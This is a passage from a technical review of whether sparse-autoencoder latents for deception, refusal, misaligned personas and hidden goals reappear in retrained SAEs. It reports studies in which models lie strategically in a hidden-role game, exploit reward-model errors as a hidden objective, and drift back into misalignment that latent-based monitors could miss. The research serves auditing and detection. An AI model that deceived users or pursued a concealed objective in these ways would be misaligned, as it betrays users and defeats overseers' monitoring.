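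These results are stronger evidence for the role of a set of latents than for that of any single latent. Misalignment fell sharply only once the set had about 13 members, and penalising just the three latents added at that point did little. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also built 15 sets using different fine-tuned models and selection rules, and sets of the same size did about equally well. Although many of the sets overlap, success with one set doesn't show that its members are the model's only persona latents.

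With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, reaching about 32% after two passes through the data in one run, even though the penalty stayed close to zero, meaning the 20 latents were still blocked. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer 20 activations with those of the original model as the model generated each word. The harmful signal was therefore present at layer 20, but mostly outside the blocked latents. A new search found 20 more latents with about 60% of the first group's steering power, and blocking both groups worked better than blocking the first alone.

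A monitor that covered only the original 20 latents might well have missed the misalignment when it returned. The SAE was fixed throughout, so a named latent can stop tracking a behaviour when the model changes, even if the SAE is not retrained.

### Which kind of repetition each study supplies

| Study | Same latent in a retrained SAE | Similar label in another model | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
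| Yeo and colleagues | Not tested | Latents about caution and approval | In Gemma and Llama |
| Kazei | Not tested | Not tested | From three different directions in Qwen3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | In many fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o |
| *Finding “misaligned persona” features* | Not tested | Sarcasm and evil characters, as in GPT-4o | In Llama and Qwen |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Not tested | Not compared | In three models, each with its own SAE |

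The last column is the fullest, but it provides the least evidence about individual latents. Researchers can get the same effect without an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for emergent misalignment by subtracting average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Removing that direction made many different misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that language models represent something like a harmful persona, but it doesn't show that an SAE would represent it with the same latent each time.

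Two of the studies trained more than one SAE on the same layer, which came close to a direct test. Yeo and colleagues took the Gemma Scope SAEs for five layers and trained them further on chats. The original SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the further-trained ones with 0.98. Both versions therefore represent the refusal direction, and training on chats improves the representation. But the researchers didn't check whether the same latents represented it in both. A match would also have been weaker evidence than one from a new seed, because the further-trained SAEs began as copies of the originals. Comparing the public Gemma Scope SAEs with one another has a similar weakness, since they share a seed.

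The persona replication trained three more SAEs on layer 11 of Llama, each with a different mixture of text. The SAE trained only on ordinary text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than the SAEs whose training included chats. This preliminary result compares how many relevant latents each SAE had and how strongly they steered the model. It doesn't match individual latents, so it doesn't show whether the "evil persona" latent has a counterpart in the other three SAEs. The result still suggests that an auditor could miss a persona because of the SAE's training text. OpenAI found its persona latents with an SAE trained only on pre-training text, but that SAE had 16 times as many latents and was trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

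After a reader asked whether the replication's latents depended on the random seed, the author ran a quick check by fine-tuning each model with three seeds. For Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same all three times, including all ten chosen latents. For Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the ten chosen. The check shows that fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifts many of the same latents each time. It does not show whether a retrained SAE would contain those latents, because the SAE stayed the same throughout.

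## Case studies of deception and hidden-goal features

Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet made deception latents widely known. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU SAEs of different sizes on the model's middle-layer residual stream and reported latents for deception, secrecy, power-seeking and similar themes.

### Deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

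Some of these latents clearly affect what Claude does. When the researchers clamped a latent for secrecy to five times its highest normal value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though a transformer can't do that. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer, and clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Neither label mentions deception, so a search for "deception" latents could have missed both.

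Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of such latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The text that activates the latents supports this warning. The "treacherous turns" latent fires on passages about companies that win people's trust and add advertisements once they dominate a market, and the "biding time" latent fires on characters waiting for revenge. A model needs something like these latents to follow stories about people, whether or not it has hidden goals.

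They also named feature splitting as a possible source of error, since another dictionary might group the fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty differently and change some results. They had seen no evidence of this, but their steering experiments couldn't have revealed it because each used a latent from only one dictionary.

The paper did compare the three dictionaries on other subjects. In this table, a dead latent is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column counts the entries under "deception and social manipulation" in the paper's appendix of safety-relevant latents.

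| Latents | Dead | Still alive | Latents for San Francisco | Listed deception latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 | 0 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 11 | 9 |

The San Francisco latents are a clear case of feature splitting. The appendix lists only examples, and none of them, on any subject, come from the middle dictionary, so the zero in the last column doesn't mean that this dictionary had no deception latents.

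The internal conflict latent comes closest to a safety latent followed across all three dictionary sizes. Templeton and colleagues mapped its neighbours in each dictionary by cosine similarity and found areas for trade-offs, for opposing principles, and for guilt and reluctance. They didn't report which latent in the larger dictionaries corresponds to the original, or whether steering with that latent would make Claude admit that it remembers the word, as steering with the original does.

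*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tries to trace safety latents across dictionary sizes by their labels. By its count, seven of the 22 latents in the appendix from the smallest dictionary have related latents among those listed from the largest, and 15 don't. The post treats this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the appendix isn't exhaustive and was 80% confident that the largest dictionary contains counterparts for at least some of the missing latents.

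The objection is a good one, and the matching is also subjective. The post pairs "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a latent for people fooling or tricking others, which is a loose match. It leaves a latent about betrayal and double-crossing unmatched, although "treacherous turns" seems an equally close match for it. The count is therefore weak evidence for or against persistence. Comparing the decoder directions would give a much better answer, but only Anthropic could do that.

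Rarity is a more serious obstacle to finding a hidden goal. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. If the same rule holds for goals, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for a goal that appears once in a billion tokens. A missing latent also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% had a latent in the largest dictionary.

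### Lies told while deception latents stayed silent

A latent that responds to stories about deception might still detect lies by the model itself. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. A prewritten transcript puts the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of one side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Lying might let the model win, while telling the truth would probably make it lose. All 38 models lied at least once, though the prompt had told them to play ruthlessly to win.

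The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents. They searched the latents' labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation" and checked whether the matching latents were active during the lies.

| Latent | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent in most examples |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent in most examples |
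| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

The first four were also silent on selected transcripts in which a simulated stock trader conceals insider trading from its managers.

It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because DeLeeuw and colleagues don't say how many lies they examined or how often each latent fired. Their word "most" implies that the four silent latents did fire on some lies. In an appendix, they describe latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which could mean that the latents fired or only that they kept turning up in the label search. They also report no comparison with truthful answers. Latent 5665 may have fired because the game is about secret roles, in which case it would fire on an honest speech too.

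Even if the four latents really were silent, there are several possible reasons, and different tests would support each of them:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The latent also stays silent on new text that fits its label |
| Splitting or absorption | Narrower latents fire on the lies and carry part of the general latent's direction |
| A different kind of deception | The latent fires on stories about liars, but not when the model lies |
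| Dependence on one dictionary | SAEs with other seeds have no counterpart of the latent, or have a deception latent that does fire on the lies |

*The Secret Agenda* includes none of these tests. For latent 10248, the third explanation is probably enough, because a latent for misinformation in the news has no obvious reason to fire on a speech in a party game. The two general deception latents are harder to explain. Absorption is plausible, since Chanin and colleagues found it throughout Gemma Scope. Looking at other Gemma Scope SAEs could help test for splitting, but not for seed dependence, because they all share the same seed.

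#### Steering did not stop the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents from an SAE made by the interpretability company Goodfire. The latents had labels about deception, secrecy, identity and related subjects. When a deception latent was turned all the way down in a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model still falsely claimed to be a snail. Steering a latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme also failed to stop the lying. Turning down banana latents, however, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

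There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the answers much less coherent. Turning up a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. The second exception is a particular problem for choosing latents by their labels, because that label doesn't suggest honesty. The researchers ran few trials, and they acknowledge that latents involved in lying may also be necessary for playing the game at all.

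The researchers had more success with unlabelled latents. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared the SAE activations for answers that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But in an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the latents that best separated them were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These latents could be responding to the model placing an order, which would separate the groups equally well if the trade were legal, so the experiment is weak evidence for a signal of deception.

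### Lie detectors with and without an SAE

A trained probe is a better test of whether the information is there because it doesn't depend on finding one good latent. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. The prompt contains the facts that the deceptive answer contradicts.

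A detector trained on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.993. Another, trained on 1,598 SAE latents whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", had an AUROC of 0.903. Both are far better than guessing, but the SAE detector ranked a truthful answer as more deceptive than a deceptive one in 9.7% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for the raw-activation detector. The gap remained when the training set was reduced from 3,250 examples to 300, although choosing relevant latents in advance should help most when examples are scarce.

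The gap doesn't show that the SAE lost the signal, because the detectors differed in two other ways. The SAE detector could use only latents with the right words in their labels, so its performance also depended on the labels. The internal-conflict latent from Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, would probably have failed this filter. In addition, the raw detector used the activation at the last token, while the SAE detector used the maximum, minimum and mean of each latent over the whole answer.

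In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a closer comparison on Gemma 2 27B. Using 1,000 examples from DolusChat, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw activations at layer 31 and on all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie. The table shows AUROC for ordinary logistic regression. For the last two columns, they asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive and read the activations after that question. They trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

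| What the model lies about | DolusChat probe, raw | DolusChat probe, SAE | New probe, raw | New probe, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

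The DolusChat probes perform about equally well on raw activations and SAE latents, but on three of the four tests this is because neither works. The new probes are better evidence that the SAE preserves the signal, because they work reasonably well on most of the tests and their scores on raw activations and SAE latents still differ by no more than 0.03. When a probe can use every latent, the SAE seems to lose little information about deception, at least at this layer.

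The scores of 0.35 and 0.31 are well below chance, so these probes tended to rank truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues found a stronger reversal in a Mistral model and suggest that a plain fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge have opposite representations. They also note that the artificial training data may differ too much from the tests. If the representations are opposite, a latent that detects one kind of lie might not activate on the other, and a "deception" latent that recurred in every retrained SAE would still miss many lies.

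### Why a probe can work when no latent does

A linear probe has a direction w and scores an activation h by w · h. If r is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the same score is

w · h = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + zₘ(w · dₘ) + w · b + w · r

The signal can therefore be spread over many latents that each contribute a little, and part of it can lie in r, which no latent represents.

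Suppose that 100 latents are each slightly more active during lies, by 0.2 standard deviations, and vary independently. If their values roughly follow a bell curve, each one separates lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, which would be easy to dismiss as noise. Their sum, however, differs by 0.2 × √100 = 2 of its own standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Real latents are sparse and often correlated, so these exact numbers won't apply, but many weak latents can still form a much stronger signal together.

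An SAE trained with another seed would divide the score among different latents, but the total would stay the same because it depends only on the language model and the probe. A raw probe for deception can therefore give the same score when the dictionary changes, even if every latent that contributed to that score disappears. However, the probe depends on the examples used to train it, as the transfer results on Gemma show.

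Moustafa and colleagues report some direct evidence that the representation of deception is partly distributed. They tested a method that repeatedly finds the best linear direction for deception and removes it from the activations. On the Mistral model's lies about itself, this method still had an AUROC of 0.82 at the deeper of two layers, compared with 0.84 for ordinary logistic regression. The evidence comes mainly from this one kind of lie, since the probes transferred poorly to the others.

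### Deception latents and reports of experience

Some claims about language models depend on a few deception latents. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families often describe having an experience when prompted to focus on their own focus. To test whether such reports are just roleplay, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with deception and roleplay latents from Goodfire's SAE and asked the model whether it was conscious.

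Suppressing any of the six deception and roleplay latents that Berg and colleagues show made the model say yes almost every time when asked whether it had experiences, and amplifying them made it say yes much less often. If these reports were a performance, suppressing the latents should have made them rarer. Berg and colleagues conclude that latents associated with deception and roleplay control the reports, though they don't treat this as direct evidence of consciousness. An obvious further reading is that the model is being deceptive when it denies having experiences.

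That reading depends on the latents doing what their labels suggest. One of the six has the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as the latent that failed to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the snail game. Both groups used Goodfire's SAE for this model, so it is very probably the same latent. It changed answers about consciousness at a strength of 0.6 but didn't stop a plain lie at a strength of 1. The latent may affect only some kinds of deception, or it may influence how the model talks about itself without controlling honesty. In either case, the steering result doesn't establish that the denials are lies.

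Berg and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds, but these seeds varied the model's answers, not the training of the SAE. Using six latents makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it could still depend on that particular dictionary because all six come from the same training run.

Two later papers question the interpretation without retraining the SAE. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from three families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, and found no reliable evidence that they believe they are sentient. It acknowledges some tension with Berg and colleagues' result and notes that a model can avoid lying and still be wrong about its own sentience. If so, making a model more honest would not make its reports of experience accurate. The paper suggests combining SAE steering with its own method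 of probing for beliefs.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models may take descriptions of experience from human writing without representing them as a performance. The deception latents would then have nothing to respond to, so their inactivity wouldn't indicate sincerity. Berg and colleagues had listed this possibility as a limitation of their study. The objection would apply even if every retrained SAE contained the same six latents, because it concerns what a deception latent's inactivity means.

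### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The best-known test for hidden goals is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

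Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

Auditing with SAEs depends less on the seed than monitoring does, because an auditor can use a latent as a lead and then confirm it in the training data or the model's behaviour. A second dictionary wouldn't need to contain the same latent, since any latent that drew attention to reward models could have started the same investigation. A misleading latent would have wasted the team's time but probably not changed its conclusion. The objective was also known to be real, because the researchers had trained it into the model.

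It is still unknown whether another dictionary would have led a team to the same answer, because the game didn't give different teams independently trained SAEs. This model was a fairly favourable case because its training included many documents about the errors it later exploited, so an SAE trained on similar text would have had many chances to learn the topic. A goal that arose without such documents might appear too rarely for most SAE training runs to learn a latent for it, and auditors without the training data would have fewer ways to check a lead or make up for a missing one.

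### Tests that change the configuration

None of these studies retrained an SAE with a new seed and looked for the same deception or hidden-goal latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came closest to testing persistence across dictionary sizes, but it didn't match its deception latents across the three dictionaries. The lie-detector comparisons vary the probe's inputs while keeping the dictionary fixed.

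*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents related to the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The researchers found these latents by having the model write answers in different personas. When they generated the answers by a different procedure, only two of the five latents stayed the same. As with refusal, the latents that researchers find depend partly on how they search, even within a fixed model.

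Researchers could directly test whether at least one latent, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", persists across seeds. Goodfire has released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, so another group could train a second SAE on that layer with a new seed and look for a counterpart. If they found one, they could repeat the consciousness question and the snail game with it.

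## How to test one named feature, and training methods that make features repeat

No published study seems to have tracked a latent labeled as deception, refusal or a hidden goal across many retrained SAEs, though such a result could exist in an appendix or under another name. Even Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs, report on groups of latents rather than on a single latent with a safety label. The experiment would be fairly easy to run on an open model.

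### A test for one latent

A researcher who finds a "deception" latent in one SAE can use a five-step test to see how much the latent depends on that SAE.

1. *Retrain.* Train several SAEs with new seeds at the original width, then several at each of a few other widths. The new runs should change both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Published experiments usually change only one of these, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out. This step supplies the comparisons and rules nothing out by itself.
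2. *Look for a single match.* Compare encoder rows and decoder directions with those of each new SAE. A match rules out a direction that only one seed produces. The comparison should keep the sign of the cosine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value, which would count a latent pointing the opposite way as a match.
3. *Look for a joint match.* Check whether a small group of new latents can rebuild the old direction. Success rules out the possibility that the direction has disappeared when it has only split, provided the search has the safeguards described earlier (a fixed group size and a comparison with random directions).
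4. *Compare activations on held-out text.* Use text that played no part in finding or labelling the latent. It should include several kinds of deception, some lies by the model itself, and truthful passages on the same subjects. Agreement here rules out absorption, and also latents that share a direction but fire on different things.
5. *Compare steering effects.* Push equally hard along the old and new directions, on the same prompts, with random directions as a control. Agreement rules out a counterpart that looks right but does nothing.

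The last step matters because similar-looking latents can behave differently. In an experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents whose top examples and output words looked alike. In each group, only one latent had a steering effect on the chosen prompt. The researchers picked the groups for this property, so the result doesn't show how common it is. Barez and colleagues also note that if removing a latent leaves the behaviour intact, other latents may be expressing the same concept.

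The steps are most useful in combination:

| Single match | Joint match | Fires on the same text | Same steering effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The latent persists |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Absorption, or a detector for something else |
| No | Yes | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group | The latent has split, and a monitor should read the whole group |
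| No | No | No | Yes, from some other latent | Several directions can cause the behaviour |
| No | No | No | No | This SAE missed the feature, or the original latent is an artifact |

Only repeated retraining can separate the two explanations in the last row.

### How many retrainings a claim needs

Let p be the latent's reappearance probability, and suppose it has a match in all n new SAEs. The chance of that is pⁿ. Values of p that make pⁿ smaller than 5% fit the result badly, so with 95% confidence

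p > 0.05^(1/n)

If the latent has no match in any of the n SAEs, the same reasoning gives p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Retrained SAEs | All match: p is above | None match: p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Five runs are enough to distinguish latents that almost always return from those that rarely do. A latent with p = 0.05 would match in all five runs about three times in ten million. Showing that a latent is stable, meaning it returns at least 95% of the time, takes 59 matches in a row, which would happen only 17% of the time even for a latent with p = 0.97. If one run fails to match, the researcher needs 93 runs in total. Four matches in five runs show only that p is above 0.34.

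The SAE in which the researcher found the latent doesn't count toward n. The bound also applies only to the kind of retraining the researcher did. Five seeds at one width give no information about other widths. Training one seed at each of five widths doesn't solve this, because p may change with width and the five results then wouldn't share a single p.

Repeated SAE training is affordable for small models. In *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), training one SAE on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on a single H100 processor, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours. Fifty million tokens is probably too few, given how much data Ghosh and colleagues found that reproducible latents need. With 500 million tokens, 59 runs would take a little over five days on the same processor if training time grows in proportion. For an SAE as large as the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4o, even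 five retrainings might be too expensive.

### The bias from choosing the best-looking latent

These bounds assume that the researcher chose the latent before seeing which ones matched in the new SAEs. Suppose instead that the researcher chooses from 1,000 latents after seeing the results, and that each has p = 0.3. The chance that a given latent matches in all five new SAEs is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so two or three of the 1,000 will do so by luck. If the researcher reported one of these, they would conclude that p is above 0.55 when it is 0.3.

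The remedy is to choose one latent before any retraining, or to choose it after the first few retrainings and count only later ones. Correcting for the size of the search is also possible, but it greatly weakens the conclusion. With 1,000 candidates, the 5% error rate must be divided by 1,000, so matches in all five of five retrainings show only that p is above 0.14.

Choosing the latent before any retraining avoids biasing the estimate of p, but the latent's other scores can still be inflated. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent, for instance, ranked first in a search that steered with 1,000 latents. The top score in such a search is usually due partly to luck, such as a good fit with the particular prompts. The latent's counterpart in a new SAE will therefore tend to look weaker even if the two are equally good, so a fair comparison needs new prompts for both.

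The search for a counterpart can also bias the test toward finding a match. If a researcher steers with the 50 nearest latents in the new SAE and keeps the one that behaves most like the original, some resemblance is almost guaranteed. It is safer to pick the counterpart by its direction before steering with it.

### The case for consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAE researchers should routinely measure and report agreement between seeds. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to write new labels for every SAE, and nobody can replicate findings that depend on those labels. They propose measuring agreement as the average absolute cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one pairing.

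They also think pessimism about agreement has gone too far. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, scored about 0.80. This is the best case, because for each architecture they kept the settings with the highest score. It is also an average cosine, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents had a match. The average hides a large difference between rare and common latents:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with the matched latent |
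|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| Over 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

Feature pairs with closer directions had more similar labels. A language model rated how alike the two labels in a pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Brzozowski and Chung mention one proposed explanation, that the SAEs in the two studies had different proportions of dead latents. A dead latent stops learning and is unlikely to match anything, so which architecture appears more consistent can depend on how many latents died and whether the researchers counted them.

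The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental support. Song and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees two dictionaries agree if both reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents and no two sets of k latents can produce the same activation. But the theorem relies on a special set of k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k latents. With 16,384 latents and only two active at a time, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶ examples, but the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it can't explain the 0.80.

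Their synthetic experiments use known features, so they can compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the learned directions matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because several latents were good versions of the same feature and each run paired them differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. In both cases, agreement between runs understated how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

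Song and colleagues argue that latents from a single run are fine for exploration, but that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. This is their reply to critics who say that useful research doesn't need perfect consistency. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that papers report stability across seeds and the shares of dead and duplicate latents, and that they describe an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

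### Training methods that raise agreement

*Aligned training*, from May 2026, changes how the encoder and decoder relate. Brzozowski and Chung start from an SAE with one latent that must reconstruct a single activation x exactly. Its output is (e · x)d, where e is the encoder row and d is the decoder direction, so x must be a multiple of d and e · d must equal 1. In real SAEs, many latents have e · d near 1, but a substantial group has e · d near 0. These latents tend to have worse labels and no counterpart in other SAEs. Across latents, e · d had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched its nearest counterpart in another SAE, and 0.32 with label quality.

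The method forces every latent into the first group. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder row is

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

which always gives e · d = 1. If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.4, 0.3), for example, e is (1, 0.3). The part along d is fixed and the rest can still vary. An older method, weight tying, makes e and d identical, which also prevents dead latents but worsens reconstruction.

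On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. In ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead, and alignment cut that to almost none. Aligned SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma also agreed more between seeds throughout training, though Brzozowski and Chung show this gain only in a plot and don't give a number.

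They attribute the gain to removing a degree of freedom that let dictionaries trained from different seeds diverge. But the constraint fixes only one number per latent, and an encoder row for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. Reviving dead latents may explain part of the gain, because dead latents stay close to their random starting points and lower the average score. If so, alignment might raise the score for the whole dictionary without much improving the score of a latent that was already alive.

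Other approaches use more than one SAE. Luke Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two in parallel and penalized differences between them, which doubles the training compute. An *ensemble* keeps the latents of several independent SAEs. If a latent's reappearance probability is 0.2, a set of eight new SAEs has an 83% chance of containing it (1 − 0.8⁸). An ensemble therefore misses fewer features, and two ensembles agree more than two single SAEs do, even though training is no more reliable. The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues instead keeps only the latents that return most often.

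Another training method gives latents a fixed order by training the first latent to reconstruct as much as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. This can break some ties between dictionaries that are equally good overall, but not all of them. For example, if a concept is spread evenly around a circle, such as the time of day, every direction is an equally good choice for the first latent.

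### Agreement that comes from the method

A researcher could easily produce high agreement by freezing every decoder at the same random directions. All the SAEs would then match perfectly without having learned anything. A serious training method might do something similar in a less visible way, and *Archetypal SAEs* are the main example of this concern.

Fel and colleagues (2025) designed these SAEs for image models and reported that they were more stable. Each decoder direction has to be a weighted average of points that represent real data:

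D = WC

Each row of C is the centre of a cluster of activations, and each row of W is a set of nonnegative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version also allows a small offset. Brzozowski and Chung found that different runs used the same C and began with each direction equal to one cluster centre, so the decoders were identical before training.

SAEs were trained with and without the constraint, and with and without the shared start, to separate the effects of the two. The distance in this table is one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means more agreement. The image data came from pictures of rabbits.

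| SAE | Distance, images | Explained variance, images | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The agreement between runs came entirely from their shared start, and adding the constraint made both agreement and reconstruction worse. Another experiment used different random starts for Archetypal SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

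This is convincing for the settings they tested, but they tested only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and they didn't search over training settings. They were also promoting their own method. They don't dispute that the constraint may be useful in other ways, such as tying each latent to recognisable data.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that when activations are clustered far from zero, even unrelated directions pointing towards them have high cosine similarity. Cluster centres from Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. A test of a named latent should therefore also measure the cosine similarity between unrelated latents in the same dictionary.

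One reply to the objection that agreement can be forced is to start every run from a different point and measure the distance between runs throughout training, as Brzozowski and Chung recommend. If the distance starts high and falls, something other than the starting weights is making the runs more alike. Another reply comes from Song and colleagues' synthetic data, where agreement rose and fell with the recovery of true features. But those SAEs started independently and had no pressure to agree, so the result doesn't carry over to a method that adds such pressure.

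Runs that converge from different starts could still all be wrong in the same way, like the "red triangle" latents in the earlier example of coloured shapes. The random-weight GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used would be a good control. Ordinary SAEs lost their stability on it, so if a new training method kept its latents stable there, the agreement would probably come from the method. For a single latent, the comparison of steering effects also gives some protection, because there is no particular reason to expect a direction imposed by the method to change the model's behaviour.

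### Neurons and natural language autoencoders

Some researchers now avoid the problem by not using an SAE. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into understandable parts, but has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

#### Neurons

The simplest alternative is to use the model's own neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so it writes a direction just as an SAE latent does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program), Shone and Dunlap answer the old objection that neurons respond to unrelated things by arguing that what a neuron writes is often clearer than what activates it. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes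 the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026, Goodfire), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues similarly found neurons to be sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed results for selected neurons in safety work. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

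Neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed or width, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones. But which neurons researchers pick still depends on how they search. In Shone and Dunlap's work, a Claude agent or a similarity search selects neurons by the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their effect on the output. A different agent or collection of text might lead to a different set of "deception" neurons.

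#### Natural language autoencoders

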